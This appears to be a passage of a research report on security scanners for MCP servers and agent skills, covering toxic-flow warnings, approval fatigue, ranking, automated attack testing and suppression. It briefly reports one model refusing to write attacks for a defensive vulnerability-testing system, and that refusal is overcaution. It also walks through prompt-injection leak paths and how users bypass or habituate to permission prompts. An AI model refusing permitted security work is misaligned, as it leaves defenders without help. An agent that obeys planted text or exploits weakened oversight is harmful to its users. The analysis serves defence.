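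Companies that check source code for bugs know more about what makes developers act. At Facebook, developers fixed almost none of one tool's findings when the tool sent them a list, but over 70% when it commented on code they were changing. Toxic-flow warnings are harder to act on, because heeding one may mean giving up a tool the developer chose to install.

### What users of scanners see

*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) comes closest to a test on users. Its researchers built a mock marketplace for MCP servers that included some malicious ones, and asked 20 people, including students, developers and security practitioners, to choose from it. The participants had only the descriptions and their own sense of what looked legitimate, so the study tests whether people spot danger unaided, not whether a warning would change their choice.

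Visitors to ClawHub, a public hub for agent skills, see warnings. For *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) collected the hub's published scan results for about 85,000 skills. NVIDIA's SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of them and reported at least one finding rated low or above on 91.4%. Tencent's A.I.G reported such findings on 55.2%.

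Most people who ignore these recommendations probably come to no harm. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis that confirmed 157 of 98,380 public skills (0.16%) as malicious, though they agreed on only 95 when they checked the 157. If 0.16% of ClawHub's skills are malicious and SkillSpector recommends against all of them, about 1 in 290 of its recommendations concerns a malicious skill. The true share could be several times higher, because the analysis counted only confirmed cases and a skill can be dangerous without being malicious. But a user who has installed a few flagged skills without trouble has little reason to heed the next recommendation.

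ClawHub publishes both download counts and scan results, so someone could check whether downloads of a skill fall after a scanner flags it. No one seems to have published this comparison. It also wouldn't show whether people who downloaded a flagged skill had read the warning.

### How maintainers respond to reports

The evidence on people who write MCP servers is better. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced what happened after 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers became public. Maintainers fixed 41 of them, 33 with high priority. They replied to another nine without fixing them, and ignored three. Fixes took 37.3 days on average, and four of the 41 left the server exploitable.

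A scanner's raw output would probably get a worse response. These 53 cases came from a public vulnerability catalogue or from GitHub issues that the researchers had judged valid, so the false reports had already been sorted out. The type of remedy matters too. Maintainers removed the feature in only 3 of the 41 fixes. In the others they rewrote code, filtered input or isolated the server, and users kept the functionality they had installed it for.

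A maintainer often can't do the same for a toxic flow, because the flow's tools may come from several servers. Even when a defect belongs to one server, there may be nobody ready to receive the report. For *Exposed by Design* (2026), researchers sent 68 advisories about MCP servers in roughly ten weeks. Most of the servers' authors were individual developers, and many had no security contact or process for handling reports. The researchers have not yet published response rates, but they argue for measures that don't depend on each author, such as platforms that require authentication by default.

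A hub can act on a warning for all its users at once by removing a skill. When *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) came out, 8 of its 76 confirmed malicious skills were still available on ClawHub. However, users lose little when a malicious skill is removed, so this figure doesn't show how willing people are to give up a useful tool.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

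Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%.

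A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of prompts if 99 of every 100 concern harmless commands. Testing whether people notice the exception requires planting one, as Anthropic did. A research vendor hired testers for a coding study. They knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

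The testers rejected the planted command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had rejected. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the comparison has gaps. In the test environment, approving a bad command had no consequences for the testers, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. The testers who saw 50 prompts may also differ from those who saw few, which would explain part of the decline. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this test, so the 89% gives its recall but not its precision.

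Even so, the result weakens the case for counting human approval as a block on a toxic flow. The worked example in an earlier section assumed that the user lets 40% of an agent's sends through, which gave a 0.4% chance of a leak per working day. At the testers' rate of 86%, the chance is 0.86%. Many users have also removed the check. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

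Developers' own accounts are only slightly more flattering. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

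In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers were most careful about letting agents read secrets and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review. They were least careful about access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, which toxic flows depend on; 36% often approved it without close review.

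Developers who were careful in one area were not always careful in another. Among those who carefully review most of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approve some actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained. The survey can't show cause and effect, but it suggests that a scanner won't make people more careful just by describing frightening attacks.

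Prompts are also poorly suited to catching toxic flows because they show one action at a time. In the GitHub attack of May 2025, the agent's first two actions only read data, and 98.1% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' study said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. The third action, opening a pull request, is an ordinary part of programming. The user's best chance of noticing the attack is to see that the agent opened private repositories for a task about a public one, and 67.3% of respondents said they were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task.

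Some prompts give even an attentive user too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code the script contains.

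Deciding in advance what an agent may do did not help in the one experiment that tried it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond what they had asked for. It compared approval of each action, automated review, and rules that participants wrote themselves. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the written rules blocked the least overreach. Participants set most rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent tried to act, and they explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

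### How a scan report differs from a prompt

A scan report reaches the same developer under different conditions.

| | Approval prompt | Scan report |
|---|---|---|
| When it arrives | During a task, sometimes hundreds of times a day | When someone runs a scan |
| What it describes | One action the agent wants to take now | Tools the agent might combine later |
| What happens if the developer does nothing | The agent waits | Work continues as before |
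| Easiest response | Approve | Close the report |
| Cost of heeding it | One action fails, and the agent may find another way | The developer restricts or loses a tool |

The decline from 17% to 5% doesn't predict how someone will treat the first scan report they read, because they haven't yet seen 50 of them. A scan also happens outside the task, so the reader may have more time to think. But a report doesn't block anything, so a developer can ignore it without making a decision, whereas a prompt requires at least a click.

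Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. They probably reject plans mostly because the plan isn't what they wanted. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers step in while an agent works, 65% chose a misunderstood task and only 34% a risky or destructive command. The higher rejection rate for plans therefore may not mean that developers would read scan reports carefully, even though reports also arrive rarely and cover many steps.

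### Google's standard for a useful warning

Companies have long seen developers ignore static analysis tools, which look for bugs in source code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian et al., 2018) gives the usual reasons. The tool sits outside the developer's normal work, or its warnings are hard to understand, trust or act on. Some bugs are possible in theory but never show up in practice, and fixing others is more trouble than it is worth. The last two reasons also apply to toxic-flow warnings, because a path may exist for years without an attacker using it, and closing it may mean removing a tool.

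Google judges its checks by their effective false positives. A check that comments during code review must produce fewer than 10%, and one that stops the code from compiling must produce none. Sadowski chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, but she and her colleagues found it suited developers and matched limits at other companies.

A mistaken warning can still count as a success if it leads to better code. Google's book chapter on static analysis describes a check that flags calls to `contains`, which searches a table's values, because the programmer may have meant to search its keys. Sometimes the programmer did mean to search the values. The warning is then wrong about the bug, but it still improves the code if they switch to the clearer `containsValue`.

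The share of warnings that people seem to ignore depends heavily on what counts as acting on one. During a week in May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in Java programs. They fixed 640, so if only a fix counts, 84% of the warnings were effective false positives. But they filed bug reports for 1,746. If filing a report also counts, the rate falls to between 40% and 56%, depending on how many of the fixed warnings also had reports. Sadowski and colleagues conclude that many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

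A toxic-flow scanner would struggle to meet Google's limit even if its labels were perfect. Let *q* be the share of warnings that are correct and *a* the share of correct warnings on which developers act. If they never act on an incorrect warning, the effective false positive rate is

1 − *q* × *a*.

The effective false positive rate stays below 10% only if more than 90% of warnings describe an exploitable path and developers act on more than 90% of those. If every warning were correct but only 30% of developers removed or restricted a tool in response, the rate would be 70%. Agent Scan also has low precision. The MCPZoo reviewers confirmed only 28% of the alerts they checked, so even if developers acted on every confirmed alert, the other 72% would be effective false positives. Better precision is necessary, but it won't be enough if developers want to keep the flagged tools.

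Google's limit may be too strict for security, because a missed toxic flow can do far more damage than an ordinary bug. Facebook tolerates more false positives from checks that protect its infrastructure or its users' privacy, which it can do partly because security engineers handle many of those findings. A developer scanning a laptop alone has no security engineers to handle them.

### When the warning arrives

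In 2006, Google ran FindBugs every night and showed the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard because it was outside their usual workflow and mixed new findings with old ones.

Facebook saw a similar response to Infer, which looks for crashes and other errors. The Infer team first ran it overnight on the company's Android code, checked the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers best placed to fix them. The developers acted on almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the findings were false. The team then had Infer comment on code changes as developers submitted them for review, and the fix rate rose above 70%. Developers said that going back to old code meant dropping their current work, whereas a comment on a current change was about code they were already thinking about.

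This was not a randomised experiment, and the bugs differed as well as the timing. The nightly list covered existing code, while the review comments covered problems that a change had just introduced. A Google survey found a similar gap in how developers see such bugs. They regarded 74% of the issues flagged during compilation as real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the shared codebase. Sadowski and colleagues attribute this gap to testing and review, which had already caught the worst bugs in the older code.

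The equivalent moment for a toxic flow is when a developer connects a new server. In the earlier example configuration, adding the web fetcher last would raise the number of paths from 6 to 18. A scanner that ran at that moment could report the 12 new paths and name the server that created them. The developer would not yet depend on the fetcher, so giving it up would be easier than a month later. This part of the lesson plausibly transfers, although nobody seems to have tested it. But the developer has just decided to install the server, which could make them more likely to dismiss the warning.

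The survivor effect doesn't apply to agent configurations. Old code that has run for years has passed a kind of test, but an old configuration may have been safe only because no attacker has yet written anything the agent reads. A trouble-free history is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for a configuration than for code. Warnings shown only when a configuration changes would never reach people whose risky setup stays the same, so those people would still need an occasional full scan.

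### Fixes that keep the tool

Google makes many of its warnings easy to act on by supplying the fix. For some errors, a team prepares the corrected code and sends it to the code's owners, who only have to approve it. Of the developers who received such a fix, 57% were happy about it, 41% were neutral and 2% objected.

A scanner can't offer a painless fix if the only remedy is to disconnect a server. Often the developer can keep the server and use a narrower remedy, such as Lockdown mode or a GitHub token limited to public repositories. People seem open to limits of this kind. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 81.3% said they were more willing to grant access with clear bounds. Wu and colleagues asked about granting agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible. Both findings are about what people say they would accept.

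A scanner that relies on tool descriptions can't detect remedies such as sandboxing, so it will repeat the warning after the developer has applied one. The developer learns that acting on a warning doesn't make it go away, and may reasonably ignore the next one. A clear fix is therefore likely to change behaviour only if the scanner can check that the developer has made it. For an unrestricted shell, the narrower remedy is a sandbox, which Anthropic describes as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

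Assigning warnings to a named person does not ensure that anyone acts on them. Facebook sent its nightly list to named developers, and they ignored it. By contrast, Facebook reported that people acted on more than 80% of the findings from Zoncolan, a tool that looks for security flaws in the company's web code. When a change raises a security issue, Zoncolan notifies the security engineer on call, who can comment while the developer is still working on the change. But the tool, the bugs and the timing all differed from those of the nightly list, so it is unclear how much the engineer contributed.

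On a personal machine, the owner of a toxic flow is clearly the person reading the report, who chose the tools and is the only one who can change them. That person is also the only one who has to do without a tool that is removed. In a company, a security team may want to close a path while the developer who would lose the tool does not. Naming the developer as the owner doesn't resolve that disagreement. A security engineer who could supply a narrower token or approve a sandboxed alternative would be more likely to resolve it.

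### What repetition does

People who face the same kind of request many times tend to approve more and look less. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers of pull requests written by coding agents. Reviewers' approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot's pull requests and by 3.8 for Devin's. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more approving and 35% less. The study's analysis of the effort reviewers put into comments points more towards habituation than towards the agents having earned more trust. The paper suggests rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person.

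People show the same tendency with browser warnings. Salerno and colleagues summarise research in which people paid less attention to security dialogues after repeated exposure, and in which a warning's appearance affected how people responded. Someone who heeds a browser warning usually gives up one visit to one site, which is much less than a developer gives up by disconnecting a server they use every day. Attention to scanner warnings should decline in the same way, but people are probably less likely to obey a toxic-flow warning than a browser warning.

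How much fatigue a scanner causes depends on how often it repeats the same findings. If it scans the 18-path configuration every working night for a month and lists each path separately, it prints 360 lines, and none of the paths is new after the first night unless the configuration has changed. If the developer connects a shell in the third week, the next report lists 48 paths, and the 30 new ones appear among 18 that the developer has already learned to skip.

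## Does ranking put the exploitable paths first?

A developer facing 18 warnings may read only the first few, so their order can decide which paths get attention. Scanners order findings mainly by the kind of problem, and Snyk does not appear to have published a test of whether its higher-ranked findings are easier to exploit.

Ordering the warnings better could save a lot of reading. In the example configuration, a limited GitHub token, a closed Slack workspace and a short list of trusted domains leave only 2 of the 18 flagged paths open. If the warnings came in random order, the developer would read about 13 on average to find both. A ranking that accounted for the three settings would put those two paths at the top.

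### What decides the order today

Invariant Labs' issue codes imply a ranking, since only the E codes come with advice to fix them as soon as possible. This ranking can put a harmless finding above a dangerous one. Code E003 covers tool descriptions that give the agent instructions, and honest authors often write that the agent must call one tool before another. If the scanner reports such a sentence as an E003, the finding ranks above a TF001 about a setup like the one in the GitHub attack.

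Codes that start with the same letter can have different severities. In the audit on skills.sh, Snyk rated one W code, for insecure handling of credentials, as high and another, for exposure to untrusted content, as medium.

In Snyk's enterprise product, Evo, customers set severity when they write their policies. According to Snyk's *Policies & issues*, each policy has a severity from low to critical and up to 12 conditions, and Evo raises an issue when an asset such as a server violates it. Two servers that break the same policy presumably get the same rating, even if a narrowly scoped token protects one of them.

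Other scanners calculate a number. Trustabl's *Policy index*, which lists rules for MCP and several agent frameworks, gives the formula:

risk score = severity weight × confidence × 100

The formula weights low severity at 0.15, medium at 0.40 and high at 0.70. A high-severity finding with a confidence of 0.5 scores 35, while a medium one with a confidence of 0.9 scores 36. The formula has no term for permissions, so two paths that match the same rule with the same confidence get the same score, even if the developer's settings block one of them. Invariant Labs announced its toxic-flow score without a test of the ranking it produces.

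A single grade for a whole server, whether a letter or one of Evo's scores, cannot rank the paths through that server. It may not rank servers well either, since getcommit.dev's eight top-scoring repositories appear to be sound.

Severity ratings probably push most toxic flows down the list. Snyk reports that about 8% of developers with MCP servers have a high or critical finding. In the MCPZoo scans, Agent Scan reported TF001 on almost 20% of single servers, and a developer with several servers is more likely to have a toxic flow. The two groups of servers differ, but if every toxic flow counted as high, Snyk's figure should be much larger. Either most toxic flows are rated below high or Snyk's count leaves them out.

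### The three tools on display

Agent Scan has also shortened its toxic-flow warnings. According to the official package page for version 0.4.5, the scanner shows only the top three tools that could take part in a toxic flow unless the user sets `--full-toxic-flows`, which shows all of them. The option was no longer listed by version 0.4.17, so newer versions may not apply the same limit.

The page does not explain how the scanner picks the top three tools, or whether the limit applies to each role or to the whole warning. In the example, no role has more than three tools, so a per-role limit would hide nothing. A limit on the whole warning would show three of the seven tools, which is enough for one path. If those were `fetch_url`, `get_file_contents` and `post_message`, a developer who had already restricted all three would reasonably dismiss the warning, even though both open paths start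 with `get_issue`, which it would not have shown.

Snyk's sample report contains one warning for a data leak and one for a destructive action. If the scanner prints one warning for each kind of flow, the 18 paths all have the same rank, and the only ranking the developer sees is the choice of which tools to show.

### Precision among the first *k* warnings

The usual way to judge an order is to count how many of the first *k* results are correct:

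precision among the first *k* = (exploitable warnings among the first *k*) / *k*

If the scanner prints each path separately and both open paths count as exploitable, precision over the whole list is 2 out of 18, or 11%, in any order. A random order has the same expected precision at every *k*. A ranking that uses the developer's settings can move blocked paths to the bottom and leave the rest in random order above them.

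| Settings the ranking uses | Paths left at the top | Expected precision, first 3 | Chance that the first 3 include an exploitable path | Average warnings read to reach both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 11% | 31% | 12.7 |
| GitHub token | 12 | 17% | 45% | 8.7 |
| Token and Slack membership | 8 | 25% | 64% | 6 |
| Token, Slack and domain list | 2 | 67% | 100% | 2 |

Precision among the first three paths can't exceed 67% in any order, because only two paths are exploitable. Most of the gain comes from the last setting, since `fetch_url` is in 12 of the 18 paths. Each setting helps only if the scanner can read it. A scanner that links tools to their credentials, as agent-bom does, might match the result in the second row.

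A poor ranking can be worse than none. `fetch_url` looks alarming because it can both bring in an attacker's text and send data out, so a score based on descriptions might put its 12 paths first, even though all 12 are blocked in this setup. The developer would then read 12 false positives before reaching a path that works, and about 17 warnings on average before reaching both working paths.

Some facts greatly affect the risk but rarely change the ranking of paths on one machine. Every path becomes more dangerous if the user has approved all tool calls in advance or switches to a model that follows planted instructions more often. These facts help to decide which of two developers' machines to deal with first.

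Ranking paths is also safer than deleting them when the scanner makes a mistake. If it wrongly classifies the Slack workspace as closed, the paths through `post_message` move down the list but stay in it.

### Confirming a path by attacking it

A successful attack is a better reason to rank a path first than any score. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically carries out such attacks on MCP servers. The system looks for flaws that let an attacker's text reach a dangerous operation without an adequate check. It covers shell commands, requests to addresses the attacker chooses, and access to files outside the permitted folder.

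The system traces each tool's inputs through the server's source code to functions that could do harm, then matches each alert to the tool whose code contains it. For each alert, a language model writes four prompts with different pretexts, such as a request to diagnose a fault. An agent connected to the running server receives the prompts, and monitoring code in the server records whether the attacker's text reaches the dangerous function. A model then gives each attempt two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether the agent chose the right tool and one for how far the text got. Before trying again, the system rewrites the pretext if the agent chose the wrong tool, or the attacker's text if it did not reach the function.

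Sun and colleagues ran the system on 39,884 repositories and found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, confirming each with an attack that had a visible effect. They also compared it with two other scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two security experts had checked and found free of such flaws.

| System | Harmless servers flagged | Vulnerable servers caught |
|---|---|---|
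| VIPER-MCP | 0 of 130 | 120 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 of 130 | 47 of 130 |
| Cisco's scanner | 32 of 130 | 35 of 130 |

With zero false positives in 130 servers, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. The recall is inflated because VIPER-MCP itself had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Even if it caught all 67 again, it caught 53 of the other 63, or 84%, which is still far ahead of the other two tools.

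The result does not carry over directly to toxic flows. VIPER-MCP tests one server at a time, and Sun and colleagues exclude tools meant for privileged operations, such as running shell commands. In a toxic flow, every tool may be working as its author intended. VIPER-MCP also gives its prompts to the agent as requests to carry out, whereas the attacker in the GitHub case could only write an issue and hope the agent would follow it while working on something else. A VIPER-MCP success therefore does not show how often a model would obey planted text.

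The study also shows that a single failed attack doesn't prove a path is safe. Against a server called context-sync, the agent kept cleaning up the suspicious characters in the attacker's text, and the attack succeeded only in the eighth round. When Sun and colleagues replaced the scoring of attempts with random choice, the system caught 77 of the vulnerable servers instead of 120. The choice of model mattered even more. With GPT-5.4-mini writing and scoring the prompts, the system triggered flaws in 83 to 88 servers, depending on which model ran the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in that role, it triggered flaws in at most two, because the model refused to write attacks. With that model, a scanner that moved every unconfirmed path to the bottom would have put almost all the exploitable ones there.

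Time also limits testing. VIPER-MCP takes about 15 minutes per server. If testing one path took as long, 18 paths would take about four and a half hours, and the developer would have to repeat the tests after changing the tools or the model.

Many paths can be checked with less work and without an attack. Calling `get_file_contents` on a private repository returns a refusal, which shows that the token blocks six paths. One call to `fetch_url` with an address outside the trusted list rules out 12. The member list shows whether the Slack workspace admits outsiders. These three checks produce the last row of the earlier table, and only the two remaining paths need a trial attack. The checks have to run on the developer's own machine because they use the real accounts.

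### Review by a language model

A language model can read an alert and the code around it, and judge whether something blocks the path. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, tested a limited version of this in MCP-BiFlow, which analyses the source code of MCP servers. It follows data from a tool's inputs to dangerous operations, and from outside content or sensitive data to the text that a tool returns. The second route is how an untrusted-content tool passes on an attacker's words.

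MCP-BiFlow makes most of its decisions with fixed rules. It uses a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, only when the rules cannot determine whether an attacker still controls a value or whether a check in the code stops the flow. To measure how much the model's judgements about checks contribute, Hou and colleagues ran the program on 859 findings with and without those judgements.

| Outcome | Without the model's judgement of checks | With it |
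|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 424 | 424 |
| Unresolved | 368 | 302 |
| Rejected | 67 | 133 |

The model moved 66 findings from unresolved to rejected and did not change the confirmed ones. This modestly reduces the number of findings left to review, from 792 to 726, and raises the confirmed share of them from 54% to 58%. The model may still have dismissed real problems, because the 66 findings were unconfirmed to begin with and Hou and colleagues do not report how many would have been confirmed on closer inspection.

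The model was at least as useful for finding problems as for dismissing them. Without its help in recognising which values an attacker controls, MCP-BiFlow produced 621 findings, of which 324 were confirmed. That was 100 fewer confirmed findings than with the model's help.

People still did most of the sorting. In a separate count, Hou and colleagues reviewed 549 groups of similar findings from 15,452 repositories. They marked 278 as worth reporting in a first pass, but confirmed only 118 vulnerable paths in a stricter final review. They attribute the gap to the program erring towards reporting and the reviewers towards caution, so the 21% confirmed does not directly measure the program's precision. The most common reason for rejection in the first pass, in 122 cases, was that the user's input did not control where a request went. All 118 confirmed paths ended in code execution, database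 queries or unwanted network requests, so none was a leak across several tools.

Some real findings get lost when a model makes the final decision. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the self-reviewing model missed 13 of the 94 confirmed tools (14%), although its first answer may already have missed some of them.

Invented rates for the 18 paths illustrate the effect of such errors. Suppose a model dismisses 90% of the blocked paths and 10% of the exploitable ones. On average, 1.6 blocked and 1.8 exploitable paths survive, and precision rises from 11% to about 53%. But there is a 19% chance that the model has dismissed at least one of the two exploitable paths. A patient reader can still find a dismissed path if the scanner lists dismissed warnings last, but not if it deletes them.

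A model could reach rates like these only if it could see the checks that block a path. In MCP-BiFlow, those checks were in the code the model read. In the example, they are a token's scope, a Slack member list and a domain list, and none of them appears in the tools' descriptions. A model that sees only descriptions cannot tell an open path from a blocked one, and dismissing both at the same rate leaves the expected precision at 11%. An attacker may also have written a description to influence the model.

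### Agreement between scanners

Putting a warning first because several scanners report it is a doubtful rule. Scanners overlapped little in MCPZoo, and the comparison in *Unsafe by Flow* shows that the rule would fail to prioritize many real vulnerabilities. *Unsafe by Flow* tested four existing tools on 32 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers. CodeQL caught 1, Semgrep 8, Snyk Code 10 and Ant Group's MCPScan 11.

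In their results, the four tools together caught 20 of the 32 vulnerabilities, and at least two tools caught 9 of them. A rule that ranked a finding highly only when at least two tools agreed would therefore have pushed down 11 of the 20. The benchmark contains no harmless cases, so it does not show how many false alarms the rule would also have pushed down. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in scope, since Hou and colleagues treat six of the 32 flaws as outside what MCPScan tries to detect.

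For toxic flows, agreement between scanners could fail in the opposite way. A second scanner that reads the same descriptions would probably assign the same roles and report the same 18 paths, so every warning would gain one vote and the order would not change. If an input field called "token" misled both scanners, they would agree on a mistake. Agreement is informative when the tools rely on different evidence, for example when one reads descriptions and the other reads credentials.

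### Grouping warnings by fix

The developer can clear all 18 paths in the example by disabling two tools. Every path needs a tool in each of the three roles, so clearing them all by removing tools means disabling every tool in one role. The smallest role has only two tools, `fetch_url` and `get_issue`. A scanner could report this in one sentence instead of issuing 18 warnings.

The shortest fix may remove too much functionality, because an agent that can't read web pages or issues is of little use to many programmers. The table compares this fix with other changes. The third column counts the two paths that remain open under the developer's existing settings.

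| Change | Flagged paths closed | Open paths closed | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable `fetch_url` and `get_issue` | 18 of 18 | 2 of 2 | Web pages and issues |
| Disable `fetch_url` | 12 of 18 | 0 of 2 | Web pages |
| Disable `get_issue` | 9 of 18 | 2 of 2 | Issues |
| Turn on GitHub's Lockdown mode | 9 of 18 | 2 of 2 | Issues written by strangers |
| Disable `create_pull_request` | 6 of 18 | 2 of 2 | Proposed changes to code |
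| Disable `read_file` | 6 of 18 | 1 of 2 | Files on the machine |

If a scanner ranked single changes by how many warnings each one clears, it would recommend disabling `fetch_url`. The agent could no longer fetch web pages and two thirds of the warnings would disappear, but the developer would be as exposed as before. If the scanner instead ranked changes by how many open paths each one closes, and broke ties in favor of the change that removes less functionality, Lockdown mode would probably come first for someone who doesn't need the agent to read strangers' issues. Grouping warnings saves the reader time, but it leads to the right recommendation only if the scanner has first worked out which paths are open.

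Grouping also changes the precision figure without changing the risk. The 18 warnings have a precision of 11% when printed separately and 100% when printed as one warning, which counts as correct if any path in it is exploitable. A vendor could report that improvement without improving its analysis, so comparisons between scanners need to count the same unit.

Grouping matters more as setups grow. Snyk found more than 80 MCP servers running at once in the most heavily equipped environments it examined. If 20 of 80 servers each supplied one tool for each of the three roles, the configuration would have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths. Even ranked, that list would be too long to review one path at a time, but 20 changes, such as restricting the 20 tools that can send data out, would close every path.

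## What do suppression and policy files do to the warnings and to the risk?

Suppressing a warning removes it from the report but does not change what the agent can do. A policy file that blocks a tool call closes a path, though the scanner usually keeps reporting it. In the configuration with 18 flagged paths, one rule about pull requests would close the two paths that are still open, but a scanner that relies on tool descriptions would print the same 18 warnings.

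Nobody seems to have measured how often developers suppress toxic-flow warnings, or how often they are right to do so. The documentation and source code of scanners and policy tools show what each mechanism does, but not how people use it.

### Hiding, accepting and blocking

A developer who is tired of a data leak warning (TF001) can hide it, record that the risk is acceptable, or block the path.

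| Act | Example | The warning afterwards | The path afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the warning | Ignore every TF001 | Gone | Open |
| Record an accepted risk | Suppress one finding, with a reason and an expiry date | Gone until the date | Open |
| Block the path | Stop the agent opening pull requests after it reads an issue | Usually still there | Closed while something enforces the rule |

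Tools often use the same suppression mechanism for false positives and accepted risks. The scanner *agent-shield 0.8.7*, whose source code is on Docs.rs, requires a written reason for each suppression. Its tests include the reasons "False positive: validated by middleware" and "Accepted risk: internal tool", and the scanner treats them identically. But the false positive becomes a real problem if someone removes the middleware, while the accepted risk becomes unacceptable if the internal tool starts to handle customers' data.

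Excluding files from a scan leaves even less of a record. According to Snyk's *What's new?*, its secrets scanner began to honour permanent exclusions in August 2026. The scanner never scans the excluded files, so any issues in them aren't listed as ignored, and a reviewer can't count them.

Suppression also changes what a passing scan means. Snyk's source code scanner counts a build as successful if it has no high-severity findings other than ignored ones. Someone who sees only the passing result can't tell a project with no findings from one with 40 ignored findings. According to NuGet's *SignalSentinel.Scanner 2.5.1*, SignalSentinel, a scanner for MCP servers and skills, prints a project's grades with and without suppressions side by side.

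### The whitelist in MCP-scan

Earlier versions of Agent Scan had a whitelist. PyPI's *mcp-scan* page for version 0.4.2 documents a command that whitelists an item by its type, name and hash, a short code calculated from the item's content. A whitelisted tool shows in green, under Invariant Labs' code X002, even if the scanner detects issues.

If a server's author rewrites the description of an approved tool, the hash changes, so the approval should no longer match. MCP-scan warns about changed descriptions with W003. mcpseal, a PyPI package that sits between the agent and its servers, also blocks any tool whose hash has changed and shows the old and new descriptions. But a hash of the description stays the same when the server's code, the text the tool returns or the account it uses changes. For example, `get_file_contents` keeps the same hash if the developer replaces a GitHub token limited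 to public repositories with a broader one.

The whitelist command also contributed each approval to a global whitelist unless the user added `--local-only`. It is unclear how Invariant Labs used these contributions. Sharing approvals makes some sense for warnings about hostile descriptions, because a description that is harmless on one machine is probably harmless on another. It makes little sense for toxic flows, since a developer may have approved `post_message` only because their own Slack workspace admits no outsiders.

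The whitelist seems to have disappeared when the scanner changed its name. The package page for Agent Scan 0.4.5 and the later documentation in Snyk's GitHub repository list only the commands `scan`, `inspect` and `help`. The description of the scanner's storage file also changed, from "whitelist information" to "scanner state". The whitelist command may still exist without documentation, but a team shouldn't count on it.

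### Ignored codes and baselines

Agent Scan's option `--ignore-issues-codes` removes the listed codes from the output before the scanner decides whether the scan passes. If a developer has checked today's 18 paths and ignores TF001, the scanner will also hide every later data leak warning on that machine, whichever tools cause it. An ignore list containing only TF001 had nothing to match once Snyk dropped that code, so the warnings would have come back under other names, which is inconvenient but safe.

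A baseline is more selective. The PyPI page for *mcp-triage* describes a scanner that checks MCP servers against fixed patterns and can save its current findings to a file. Later scans fail only on findings that aren't in the file and that reach a chosen severity. The file stores a fingerprint of each finding, so a finding doesn't count as new when only its line number changes. mcp-triage doesn't look for toxic flows, but a scanner that listed each path separately could use the same method to keep 18 familiar lines from appearing every night.

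The table shows how such a baseline would respond to three changes in the example. The example starts with a limited GitHub token, a closed Slack workspace and a short list of trusted domains, which leave 2 of the 18 paths open.

| Change | Flagged paths | New warnings with a baseline | New warnings if TF001 is ignored | Open paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer connects an unrestricted shell | 18 → 48 | 30 | 0 | 2 → 12 |
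| The developer gives the GitHub token access to private repositories | 18 → 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 → 3 |
| A client joins the Slack workspace | 18 → 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 → 8 |

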